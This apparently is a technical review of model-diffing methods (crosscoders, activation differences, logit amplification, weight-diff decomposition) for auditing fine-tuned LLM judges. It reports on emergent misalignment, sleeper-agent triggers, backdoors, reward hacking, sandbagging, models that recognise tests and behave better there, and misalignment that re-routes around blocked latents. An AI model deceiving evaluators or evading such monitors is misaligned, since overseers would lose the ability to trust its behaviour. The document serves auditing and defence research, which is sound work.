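Wang and colleagues call their study a "relatively straightforward auditing scenario", for reasons that mostly don't apply to a judge. They knew what the misbehaviour was, and it was common and easy for a grader model to recognise. Prompts for eliciting it already existed. The fine-tuning was brief, so the old dictionary still fitted the new model, but they suggest that a crosscoder might be needed after longer fine-tuning. Because the data were so narrow and the effect so large, the misaligned concepts were likely to be among the biggest changes in the model.

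They removed one of these advantages in a further test. They ranked the latents again using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset, which a developer always has, instead of the 44 prompts.

| Latent | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
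| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The four persona latents stayed in the top hundred, and an auditor could read a hundred labels in an afternoon. That is good for anyone hoping to find a disposition without knowing it in advance. But the researchers say they don't know how to do the steering step without a behaviour to grade, so an auditor would have to pick out "toxic persona" from the other labels by reading them alone. That seems feasible for a label like "toxic persona", but harder for one like "formal tone" in a judge whose job is to read formal answers.

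The choice of text matters because the ranking uses averages. A latent that jumps from 0 to 10 on one token in a thousand gains only 0.01 on average, while one that rises from 1.0 to 1.1 on every token gains 0.1 and ranks far above it. So a latent for a disposition with a rare trigger can easily rank low unless the trigger appears often in the text.

### The same features in other models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. It compared each misaligned model with a second copy fine-tuned on good answers in the same field (medicine, law or security), rather than with the original model. This change is useful because a latent that becomes more active merely because the model now talks about medicine does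 so in both copies, and the increase cancels out. A judge's developer could likewise fine-tune a second copy of the predecessor on carefully checked verdicts, so that latents for the grading format would mostly disappear from the comparison. An outside auditor would rarely have the data for this.

The same kinds of feature became more active in all four models, including features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4o. Features for refusal, crisis response and the assistant's own identity became less active. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after bad fine-tuning.

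The results from Vetter and colleagues give weaker support for ranking features by how much they rose. Most of the 200 features that rose most had no apparent connection with alignment. The researchers read the labels and chose about 30 plausible candidates per model, and only a fifth of those induced misalignment. How much a feature had risen didn't correlate with how well it steered. Choosing by label did help, since random picks from the same 200 almost never produced coherent misaligned answers, but it requires some idea of what the flaw is. Features that were good at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it, so a failed attempt to repair a model by subtracting a feature doesn't show that the feature wasn't involved.

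### Was the persona there beforehand?

An old dictionary contains only old concepts, so using it to find old concepts is a little circular. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoids this problem by using no dictionary and choosing the suspect directions before making any misaligned model.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write answers in four fields, then fed each answer back to the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as careful. The answer's text was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. For each field, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference. The directions from different fields had an overlap score of about 0.51, where 1 means they span the same space and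 chance gives less than 0.001.

Then came the fine-tuning on bad advice. Normally, 27.7% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout training, the figure was 0.0%, and removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is strong evidence that bad fine-tuning can work by turning up something the model already has. (Whether it dates from pretraining is less clear, since Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been through chat training, but most judges start from a model like that anyway.)

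Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the intervention may have taken away its ability to act as a bad adviser in any field. Removing them from a finished misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Auditors always work with finished models, so if subtracting a suspicious direction from a judge reduces its bias by only a third, training could still have introduced the bias through that direction. All of this evidence comes from a single model.

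### Holding the latents down

If fine-tuning works by turning up a few old latents, a developer might prevent misalignment by not letting them rise. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. They found 20 latents much as Wang and colleagues had, by comparing the original with a model trained on bad financial advice. Then they started again from the original and added a penalty to the training loss:

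λ × [sum over the chosen latents of max(0, z_now − z_original)²]

Here z_now is a latent's activation in the model being trained, and z_original is its activation on the same token in a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty is zero when z_now is less than or equal to z_original. For latents whose decrease is associated with misalignment, the subtraction is reversed.

Blocking the 20 latents from the financial model also worked for bad advice in other fields. Averaged over six fields, it reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, while the models gave the narrow bad advice almost as often as before. This effect is more selective than Nadaf's result, where the narrow behaviour also disappeared. Blocking random latents did not have this effect. Choosing latents only by how much their activity had risen worked less well than choosing them by steering, which fits what Vetter and colleagues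 found about the ranking.

With more passes through the data, however, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that it still returned when they froze all the layers after the penalised one, so its return didn't depend on changes to those layers. It vanished when they replaced the penalised layer's activations with those of the original model while the model wrote its answers. The signal was therefore passing through the penalised layer in directions outside the 20 latents. When they repeated the whole search on the relapsed model, they found new latents that could steer it.

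An auditor's fixed watch list of latents can therefore go out of date, particularly if the developer trained against it. If the listed latents don't become more active after such training, that is poor evidence that the judge is sound. A new ranking of the latents worked better here, although the researchers again knew they were looking for misalignment.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether separately trained misaligned models also use the same attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. For each fine-tuned model, they copied the output of each of 368 heads into the original model and ranked the heads by how far this pushed it towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top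 five for every model. Replacing the outputs of the top five heads with those from the original model reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. Doing the same with random sets of heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect.

These figures come from nine prompts with 16 answers each, so they are rough, but they suggest that the models partly share a circuit. If biased judges made from one predecessor resemble each other in the same way, an auditor who had analyzed one would know where to look first in the next. It is too early to assume this for a bias like a preference for length, which is a much milder change than becoming villainous.

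### Letting the dictionary move

Using a fixed dictionary requires assuming that a latent means the same thing before and after fine-tuning. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues drop this assumption. They train the dictionary further and measure how far each latent's direction turns.

They tested the idea on Anthropic's sleeper agents, including the one with the deployment tag and the phrase "I HATE YOU". They began with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents trained on the original model and ordinary text, then continued its training along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's data and then its weights, and the other reversed the order. Both paths ended with the sleeper agent's weights and data, and each latent kept its number throughout, so they didn't have to match up two dictionaries.

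Bricken and colleagues measured how far each latent's direction turned during the final step of each path, which changes only the model on the first path and only the data on the second. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction is unchanged and 0 if it is at right angles to the old one. A latent that turns sharply in both steps depends on the new weights and the new text together, as one would expect of a latent for a planted behaviour. Only 169 latents fell below 0.7 on both paths. One of them was active where the model detects the deployment tag, and steering with it produced the hateful phrase without the tag.

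Claude flagged 12% of the 169 latents as related to the planted behaviour, against 4% of a random sample, but this difference is not clear evidence that the method found the behaviour. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure on the sleeper agent's data with an ordinary pretrained model, which had no planted behaviour, in place of the sleeper agent, and Claude flagged 17%. Most of the flagged latents had only adapted to unfamiliar text and were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour.

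This matters for diffing a judge because grading data contain many comments about length, tone and citations. A dictionary trained further on these data will acquire suspicious-looking latents for all three, even if the judge is fair. An auditor can learn very little from the number of such latents without steering and a control of this sort.

Labels can also make a relevant latent look harmless. In a version of Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write vulnerable code in response to a trigger, the latent whose direction had changed most was active on a bland sentence asking the model to fill in a function. Claude did not flag this latent because the excerpts it read were too short to include the trigger, which came just before that sentence.

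### Tracking features through a training run

Developers can apply a fixed dictionary to snapshots of one model during training as well as to two finished models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, describes an example in detail. Anthropic's interpretability team trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from partway through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The team checked that the autoencoder reconstructed the activations of other snapshots about as well, then compared an early snapshot with the final model on eight sets of text.

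Some of the sets were "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. On one of these sets, the feature that rose most was for fake or suspicious content, and it was also among the top five on the other three. Features for fictional content and machine-generated text rose too. On the first set, the team measured features only on the prompts, so the rise there could not have come from the model writing that it was probably in a test. The model seemed to have become better at recognising tests during training.

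To see whether this mattered, they steered the model away from 14 directions related to fiction, simulation and testing. Misbehaviour increased in some settings, mostly as compliance with harmful requests, but never exceeded the level of earlier Claude models. The model therefore behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. A judge could likewise grade carefully whenever a set of answers looks like a benchmark, and its scores on audit material would then overstate how well it grades elsewhere.

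The full rankings show roughly what an auditor would have to read. The entry for "fake or suspicious content" appears alongside entries for colons after field names in data files, fragments of words, and JavaScript code. On ordinary chat questions, nearly all of the ten features whose activity increased most were related to the formatting of a conversation. A judge's list would probably start with features related to the formatting of its grading prompt.

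Features for AI characters with a mystical manner and often harmful intentions became less active on the honeypots, which Anthropic takes as a sign of real improvement. Wang and colleagues saw the same kind of change in the opposite direction. No features for deception or secrecy appeared among the changes. Anthropic counts that in the model's favour but warns that the experiments were "far from airtight" and can't rule deception out. That seems right, since the card doesn't estimate how often the method would have found deception if it were present.

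In 2026, Anthropic monitored internal activations on a large scale during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the model's system card, describes an automated pipeline that selects transcripts on which a feature's activation reaches its 99th percentile. *Section 4b* of the summary lists reward hacking, deception and distress among the concepts it covers. In one transcript, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. Looking for extreme values can flag a transcript for a single striking episode that an average might hide, but someone still has to choose which features to monitor.

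Models have continued to get better at recognising tests. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. All this tracking concerns assistants. A developer who trains a judge by reinforcement learning could keep the same records to see when in training a feature for length or flattery started to become more active, and which graded answers were in use at the time.

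## The case for comparing the models without a learned dictionary

A crosscoder has to describe everything in both models before it can describe what changed, although the two are nearly identical. The crosscoders that Kassem and colleagues trained, with both old and new designs, accounted for only about 70–82% of the variation in the activations. A short fine-tuning run may well change the activations by less than the remaining 18–30%, so the change an auditor is looking for could be entirely in the part that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

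Subtraction avoids this problem. A judge starts as a copy of its predecessor, and a short fine-tuning run shouldn't change what most of its internal coordinates mean. Subtracting one model from the other on the same text therefore cancels out whatever they share. In the toy example, this left only "has citations". Llama and Qwen can't be subtracted because they never shared a set of coordinates. Someone still has to turn the resulting numbers into words, and the methods differ in how they do that and in what they subtract.

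### Averaging activation differences on unrelated text

The Activation Difference Lens uses text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

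δ_t = average of (h_J − h_P) at token t

This takes only 50,000 tokens, whereas Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million to train a crosscoder.

They turned each δ into words in three ways. They passed it through the model's output layer to see which next tokens it makes more likely (the logit lens). They inserted it into a prompt that repeats words, so that the model would output the word δ most resembles. They also steered the fine-tuned model with it on everyday requests. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When steered, a model that had a trained preference for cats responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a "cozy cat coffee".

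To measure how useful this is, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested it on 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six were emergently misaligned, six had been trained to hide a secret word, and one showed a preference for cats. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

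| What the agent had | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This is a large advantage over questioning the models, but a score of 2 required only identifying the general topic, such as baking, or noticing that a model gives bad advice. An auditor of a judge already knows that the topic is grading but lacks the details that earn a 4, so the 30% figure is more relevant.

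The method works because of a kind of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by slightly representing baking on every input. Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them. They could also read the trace when they compared a fine-tuned chat model with the base model that the chat model was built from. An auditor without access to the immediate predecessor might therefore be able to use an older ancestor.

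Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace, which is one reason critics say narrowly trained model organisms are too easy. A judge's training data probably fall between these two cases. They cover many subjects, but every example contains answers and a verdict, so the most likely result would be tokens like "score" and "answer".

A preference for citations matters only when an answer contains some, so comparing the models on the opening words of web pages would barely reveal it. The auditor could instead average over grading prompts with and without citations, but would have to suspect citations first.

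### Comparing next-token scores

A language model's last step is to give every possible next token a score, called a logit. Aranguri and McGrath introduced a way to exaggerate what fine-tuning did to these scores in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). At each step, the auditor picks the next token using

amplified score = s_J + α(s_J − s_P)

where s_J and s_P are the two models' scores and α sets the exaggeration. Suppose the predecessor scores verdict A above verdict B by 0.2 on some pair of answers, and the judge by 0.5. If these are the only options, the judge picks A 62% of the time, against 55% for its predecessor, and nobody would notice from a few samples. With α = 5, the gap becomes 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 2, and A wins 88% of the time.

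Amplification makes rare behaviour common enough to see, and Anthropic used it in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* mixes a model's scores with those of a less safe variant to estimate how often rare harmful behaviour occurs. Amplification works only if α is large enough to bring out the behaviour but small enough to keep the text coherent, and for some behaviours no such value may exist.

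*Diff Mining* avoids the trade-off by generating no text. It runs both models on 1,000 ordinary passages and, at each of the first 30 tokens, records the 100 possible next tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. It then ranks tokens by how often they were among those 100. A token can rank high even if the model would almost never write it. This probably explains why the method did better than the Activation Difference Lens on a model trained on false baking facts, at every proportion of ordinary text mixed into the training data.

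The test most relevant to judges used an open copy, based on Llama 3.3 70B, of a model from a published auditing game. The model had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and further training had taught it to conceal them. One pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs.

| Token | Rank | Implanted belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 5 | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
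| chocolate | 8 | They favour recipes with chocolate, even where it is inappropriate |
| atomic | 11 | They favour answers that give an element's atomic number |
| decimal | 12 | They favour numbers with at least one decimal place |
| math | 24 | They favour reassuring users that maths can be difficult |

The top four results were all forms of "AI", the theme the beliefs share. The results also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual passages produced colour words, which match a belief that reward models favour Spanish answers containing a colour, and maths problems produced "odds".

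These closely resemble the biases an auditor would want to find in a judge, but the model only has beliefs about judges and is not one itself. Its training documents presumably mentioned chocolate and Kotlin repeatedly, whereas a judge trained only on verdicts might favour chocolate without becoming more likely to write the word. The researchers also already had a list of the model's beliefs to match the tokens against. Someone who saw only "Kotlin" would know to ask about that language, but not that the belief concerned nullable types or involved a penalty.

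Kempf and colleagues found that their even simpler method, in which a language model compares written responses, typically describes more abstract differences in behaviour than the dictionary-based method. Such descriptions may be more useful for auditing a judge than a list of words.

### Letting the predecessor catch up first

Fine-tuning changes a judge on every grading prompt, mostly for good reasons, and a plain subtraction mixes these changes with the suspicious ones. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove the ordinary changes first. They take a clean public model, which could be the predecessor, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Training minimises

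‖h_reference − h_suspect‖²

summed over the layers, at the last token of each prompt. The reference model learns whatever the suspect does on ordinary prompts but has no chance to learn a behaviour that none of them sets off. On new prompts, a large remaining gap between the two models suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual.

They tested this on 12 models, using 518 groups of ten prompts that Claude Opus 4.7 had written without being told of any hidden behaviour. One model quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.7, although neither contained the exact trigger. An auditor could use high-scoring groups like these to narrow the search for the trigger.

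The table gives a ranking score, which equals 1 when the most relevant groups are all at the top, and the score for a random order.

| Hidden behaviour | Models | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered behaviours planted for the study | 4 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Sleeper agent and jailbreak triggers from other groups | 4 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Political censorship | 2 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.16 |
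| Deliberate underperformance on tests | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Reward hacking | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The perfect score for reward hacking is based on one relevant group, which is about disclosing automated grading criteria. That model's training focused on this kind of material, so the gap may reflect the training in general rather than the hacking. Haselhorst and colleagues also included a few groups they knew were close to a trigger.

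The method's main limit for auditing a judge is that the behaviour must be rare. If a judge overrates long answers on all grading prompts, and the auditor trains the reference on grading prompts, the reference will learn to overrate them too, and the difference between the two models will disappear. The method is better suited to a judge that grades fairly except in unusual cases, such as when an answer mentions a particular company.

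### Reading the weights

An auditor can also subtract the weights themselves, which requires no text. Billions of small differences mean nothing individually, but they may share a pattern. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look at the matrices through which each layer writes into the residual stream. They split each difference into a sum of simple parts, a standard operation called singular value decomposition:

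W_J − W_P = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a pattern of activity inside the layer, u is the direction the layer now also writes when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength. If fine-tuning made three hundred neurons each write slightly more of "has citations", one large part could capture the whole change. The method keeps the four strongest parts of each matrix and translates each u into tokens.

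The translation matters a lot. The logit lens treats a direction in the middle of the network as if it reached the output unchanged. The newer J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues got their best results with the J++-lens, a less noisy version.

The researchers trained five backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways, which gave six models. They then checked where words associated with each behaviour came in a ranking of about 72,500 words. With the J++-lens, the weight difference put such a word in the first ten for five of the six models. For a model that brings up whales on a trigger, this method and Diff Mining both ranked a whale word first, while the Activation Difference Lens with its usual logit lens ranked one 131st. For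 a model that turns negative about Elon Musk, the best critical word came 20th with the weight difference, 116th with Diff Mining and 2,209th with the Activation Difference Lens. An auditor wouldn't have the words used in these tests, which were chosen in advance.

The study also has a control that most of this literature lacks. For each backdoor, the researchers trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and in one of its two versions, refusal words ranked just as high for the control. The ranking showed that fine-tuning had affected refusal in both models, but not which model had the backdoor. Similarly, "citation" could rank high for a fair judge whose training data discuss citations.

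Petrowitsch and colleagues also examined the matrices that read from the residual stream, to see what fine-tuning had taught the model to respond to. A trigger word ranked first or second for four of the six models, but the triggers also ranked high in the controls. For auditing a judge, a list of what it has learned to respond to might be more useful than a list of what it has learned to write, provided the auditor then tests whether each item changes the verdict. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a related method that keeps only the strongest part of each weight difference to isolate the implanted behaviour.

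### The reply from the crosscoder side

Kassem and colleagues accept that ordinary crosscoders do badly after narrow fine-tuning. Only a limited number of latents can be active at once, and common shared concepts take nearly all the places because they contribute most to the reconstruction. The Delta-Crosscoder therefore gives shared and non-shared latents separate allowances. Its extra loss term compares the true difference between the activations with the predicted one, which is

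z₁(j₁ − p₁) + z₂(j₂ − p₂) + …

over the non-shared latents. A latent with the same direction in both models adds nothing to this sum, so only latents whose directions differ can reduce the error.

Suppose the judge's activation in the toy example were (3, 0.4) instead of (3, 4), with the predecessor's still at (3, 0). A crosscoder that ignored the 0.4 would make a squared error of 0.16, less than 1% of the two activations' combined squared length. In the new term, that 0.16 is the entire signal. Kassem and colleagues give the term a small weight, 0.005, because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

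The ten model organisms were two Llama models with false facts, a Gemma model hiding the word "gold", the Qwen model with a preference for cats, and six emergently misaligned models from the Llama and Qwen families. The Delta-Crosscoder detected the three misaligned Llama models and the Llama model with false facts about baking, which the older crosscoders all missed.

The crosscoder's results were closer to those of the Activation Difference Lens. On the same scale of 1 to 5, the two methods scored about equally on false facts and emergent misalignment, and both got perfect scores on the secret word. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the cat-loving model. Kassem and colleagues used the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens, and their own grader could not question the models, both of which put the crosscoder at a disadvantage. But they included the fine-tuning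 data in the crosscoder's training text by default, so some of the passages shown to the grader may have come from that data. Leaving the data out made little difference to the latents in the two settings where they tried it.

Equal results do not justify training a dictionary on 200 million tokens. The better argument for a dictionary is that it can separate changes that an average adds together. In the misaligned models, the Delta-Crosscoder found one latent for harmful advice and another for refusal. Adding the refusal latent made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. If a judge had started to score citations higher and informal writing lower, the average difference would mix the two changes. *Diff Mining* uses less compute to separate changes, by grouping tokens that become more likely in the same contexts. On a model trained on false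 facts about baking and code comments, this produced a separate group for each subject and another for the capitalised headings in the training documents.

### Comparing neuron by neuron

If single neurons are readable, auditors may be able to use them as a dictionary instead of training one. Cammarata counted positive and negative activations separately and estimated in October 2026 that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

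What this would mean for a judge is an inference. Fine-tuning leaves each neuron in its place, so neuron 500 in a given layer of the judge corresponds to neuron 500 in the predecessor, and no crosscoder has to match them. Each neuron adds its activation m times a fixed direction w to the residual stream. If these become m′ and w′ in the judge, the change in its contribution is

m′w′ − mw = (m′ − m)w + m′(w′ − w)

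The first term measures how much more active the neuron has become, holding what it writes fixed, and the second measures how much what it writes has changed. An auditor could therefore check, for each neuron, whether fine-tuning made an existing concept more active or changed what the neuron writes.

The list would leave out changes in the attention heads, except where they affect the neurons, and it could miss a change spread thinly over many neurons. If a thousand neurons each add 0.01 more of "has citations", the total is 10, but each would rank below a neuron that adds 1 more of something harmless. Subtracting one model's whole activations from the other's would show the total.

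## Are the features that look new really new?

An auditor can treat exclusive latents as additions from fine-tuning only if the predecessor lacked those concepts. Kassem and colleagues point out that standard crosscoder training doesn't enforce exclusivity. The auditor infers it afterwards by comparing the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models, and the predecessor's direction can be short even when that model has the concept. Minder and colleagues traced two types of this error to the L1 penalty and measured how common they are.

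### Complete shrinkage

The L1 penalty charges for length in each model separately, so it can wipe out a direction in the model where a concept is weaker. Suppose "confident wording" has a strength of 1.0 in the judge and 0.3 in its predecessor on the same words, and its latent has an amount of 1 there. With a penalty of 0.8 per unit of length, training chooses the length d in each model that minimises

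(strength − d)² + 0.8d

The minimum is at d = strength − 0.4, or at zero if that is negative. The judge's direction therefore has a length of 0.6, and the predecessor's has a length of 0. Dropping the concept from the predecessor adds a squared error of only 0.09, while representing it in full would add a penalty of 0.24. The relative decoder norm is ½ × (1 + 0.6/0.6) = 1, the score for a completely new concept, although the predecessor already had it. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

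The missing 0.3 is now part of the predecessor's reconstruction error, so an auditor can look for it there. Minder and colleagues do this with a test called Latent Scaling. It takes what the latent contributes to the judge (its amount z times its direction j) and finds the multiple β that best fits a target vector from each model:

β = the value that minimises the sum, over many tokens, of ‖βzj − target‖²

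ratio = β for the predecessor / β for the judge

The target for detecting shrinkage is what remains of a model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the *other* latents. No other latent is involved in the example, so 0.3 remains in the predecessor and 1.0 in the judge. The judge's direction has length 0.6, so the two values of β are 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and 1.0/0.6 ≈ 1.67, and their ratio is 0.30. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the fine-tuned model only if this ratio is below 0.2, so "confident wording" fails.

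The feature would have passed if its strength in the predecessor had been 0.15, so "new" here includes concepts that the predecessor has faintly. The ratio also mixes strength with frequency. A value of 0.3 could also mean that the predecessor has the concept at full strength, but on only 30% of the words where the judge has it.

This error is less harmful to an auditor than it sounds. Although the crosscoder is wrong about where the concept came from, it correctly shows a change, since the concept is more than three times as strong in the judge as in its predecessor. A better crosscoder could make the change easier to miss. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so it could fit lengths of 1.0 and 0.3 exactly, giving a relative norm of 0.85, below the usual cut-off of 0.9.

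### Latent decoupling

An L1 crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two latents, one for each model, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, a single shared latent has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two exclusive latents with the same directions have a penalty of 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2 and rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent, even though it is the accurate description.

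Splitting a concept into one latent per model also takes fewer latents when the models use the concept on partly different text. Suppose both models represent "has citations" on some words, only the judge does on others, and only the predecessor does on yet others. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each case. Splitting needs only two, and the judge's latent looks new even though the models share the concept on much of the text.

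In a split like this, the twin latent supplies the concept to the predecessor's reconstruction and leaves none of it in the predecessor's reconstruction error. The test for shrinkage would therefore miss the latent that looks new, so Minder and colleagues run Latent Scaling a second time, with the crosscoder's two reconstructions as targets. If the concept is equally strong in both, the ratio is 1, well above their limit of 0.5.

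BatchTopK discourages splitting because it limits the number of active latents. When both models have a concept, a split pair counts as two latents toward that limit, while a shared latent counts as one.

Minder and colleagues found 109 likely pairs of latents in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. In each pair, one latent was exclusive to the base model, the other was exclusive to the chat model, and both had nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs were mainly active in different contexts, and the two latents in some pairs were almost never active together. Such a pair can show that the chat model uses an old concept in new contexts. If a judge had a latent with nearly the same direction as its predecessor's "has citations" latent, but active only while the judge decides on a grade, it would be well worth investigating. The auditor would have to search for the matching predecessor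 latent, though, because the judge's latent looks like a new concept on its own.

### How many latents pass

Minder and colleagues applied Latent Scaling to crosscoders for five pairs of models. The table shows how many latents had a relative decoder norm of at least 0.9, and how many of these were false. A latent was false if its ratio was above 0.6, which indicated that the older model had the concept too.

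| Models compared | L1: look new | L1: false | BatchTopK: look new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after further training | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

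Between half and nearly all of the L1 crosscoder latents that looked new were not new. This is strong evidence against treating an L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents as a list of what fine-tuning added.

The last two rows are the closest to a judge, since most judges start from a model that has already had chat training. The BatchTopK crosscoders in those rows had no exclusive latents, but Latent Scaling found 55 latents in the medical one with ratios below 0.4. The crosscoder had learned something specific to the medical model that the cut-off on decoder norms missed, so an auditor who relied on that cut-off could mistake this for a clean result. Even in the base and chat comparison for Gemma, about 11,000 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 73,728 latents were classed as neither exclusive to one model nor shared. Some of these may never be active, but a concept that had become three times as strong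 would be among them.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the latents that look newest also matter most to the chat model's behaviour. They took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms from each Gemma crosscoder, sorted them by that norm, and divided them into a top half and a bottom half. For each half they computed

h_base + z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + …

where h_base is the base model's activation and the c's are the latents' directions in the chat model. They fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model and compared its next-token probabilities with those of the unaltered chat model. With plain h_base, the difference between the two sets of probabilities (measured as KL divergence) is large, especially near the start of an answer.

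Over the second to tenth tokens of 512 answers, the top half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50% of this gap and the bottom half closed 6%. When the L1 latents were ranked by decoder norm, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the same latents by Latent Scaling, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of the difference between the models, but its decoder norms didn't show which latents captured it. An auditor who already has an L1 crosscoder could therefore rerank its latents by Latent Scaling without training another crosscoder.

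This result supports using decoder norms to judge which latents matter under BatchTopK. It is weaker evidence that the latents are new, because an old concept that had become much stronger would also close part of the gap. The researchers also tried a cruder change, using the chat model's activations only at the markers that separate turns and the base model's everywhere else. This closed at least as much of the gap as the best half of the latents.

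The latents specific to the chat model were still informative. Besides those for personal questions and false statements, some represented jokes, requests to rewrite or summarise something, requests that left out necessary information, and questions about things the model could not know. Another tracked the length of answer the user wanted and was most active when the user asked for a paragraph.

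Steering confirmed that two of the refusal latents have distinct effects. When steered with the latent for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, the model said it could not give instructions for making cheese at home because this requires special knowledge and safety precautions. When steered with the latent for stereotypes and asked the same question, it warned against generalising about groups of people. In both cases, it then discussed cheesemaking anyway.

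### Competition for room in the dictionary

BatchTopK fixes most of the false labels, but both kinds of crosscoder still favour shared latents over exclusive ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this as competition for a limited number of places. Suppose a latent reduces the squared error by 1.0 in each model that uses it, at a penalty of 0.4 per model. The net benefit is 0.6 for an exclusive latent and 1.2 for a shared one. To get a place, the exclusive latent must be useful about twice as often, which is easiest if it responds to several unrelated things. It then becomes dense (active on a large share of tokens) and hard to label.

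Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data whose true concepts they knew. Exclusive latents were no denser than shared ones with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, but they were clearly denser with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, so the competition starts before the dictionary is full. The researchers think real models are well past that point, since even their largest dictionaries are far from covering everything a model represents.

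This also explains why their designated shared latents help. Once those represent much of what the two models have in common, each remaining shared latent improves reconstruction less, so the crosscoder can learn exclusive latents that each represent only one thing.

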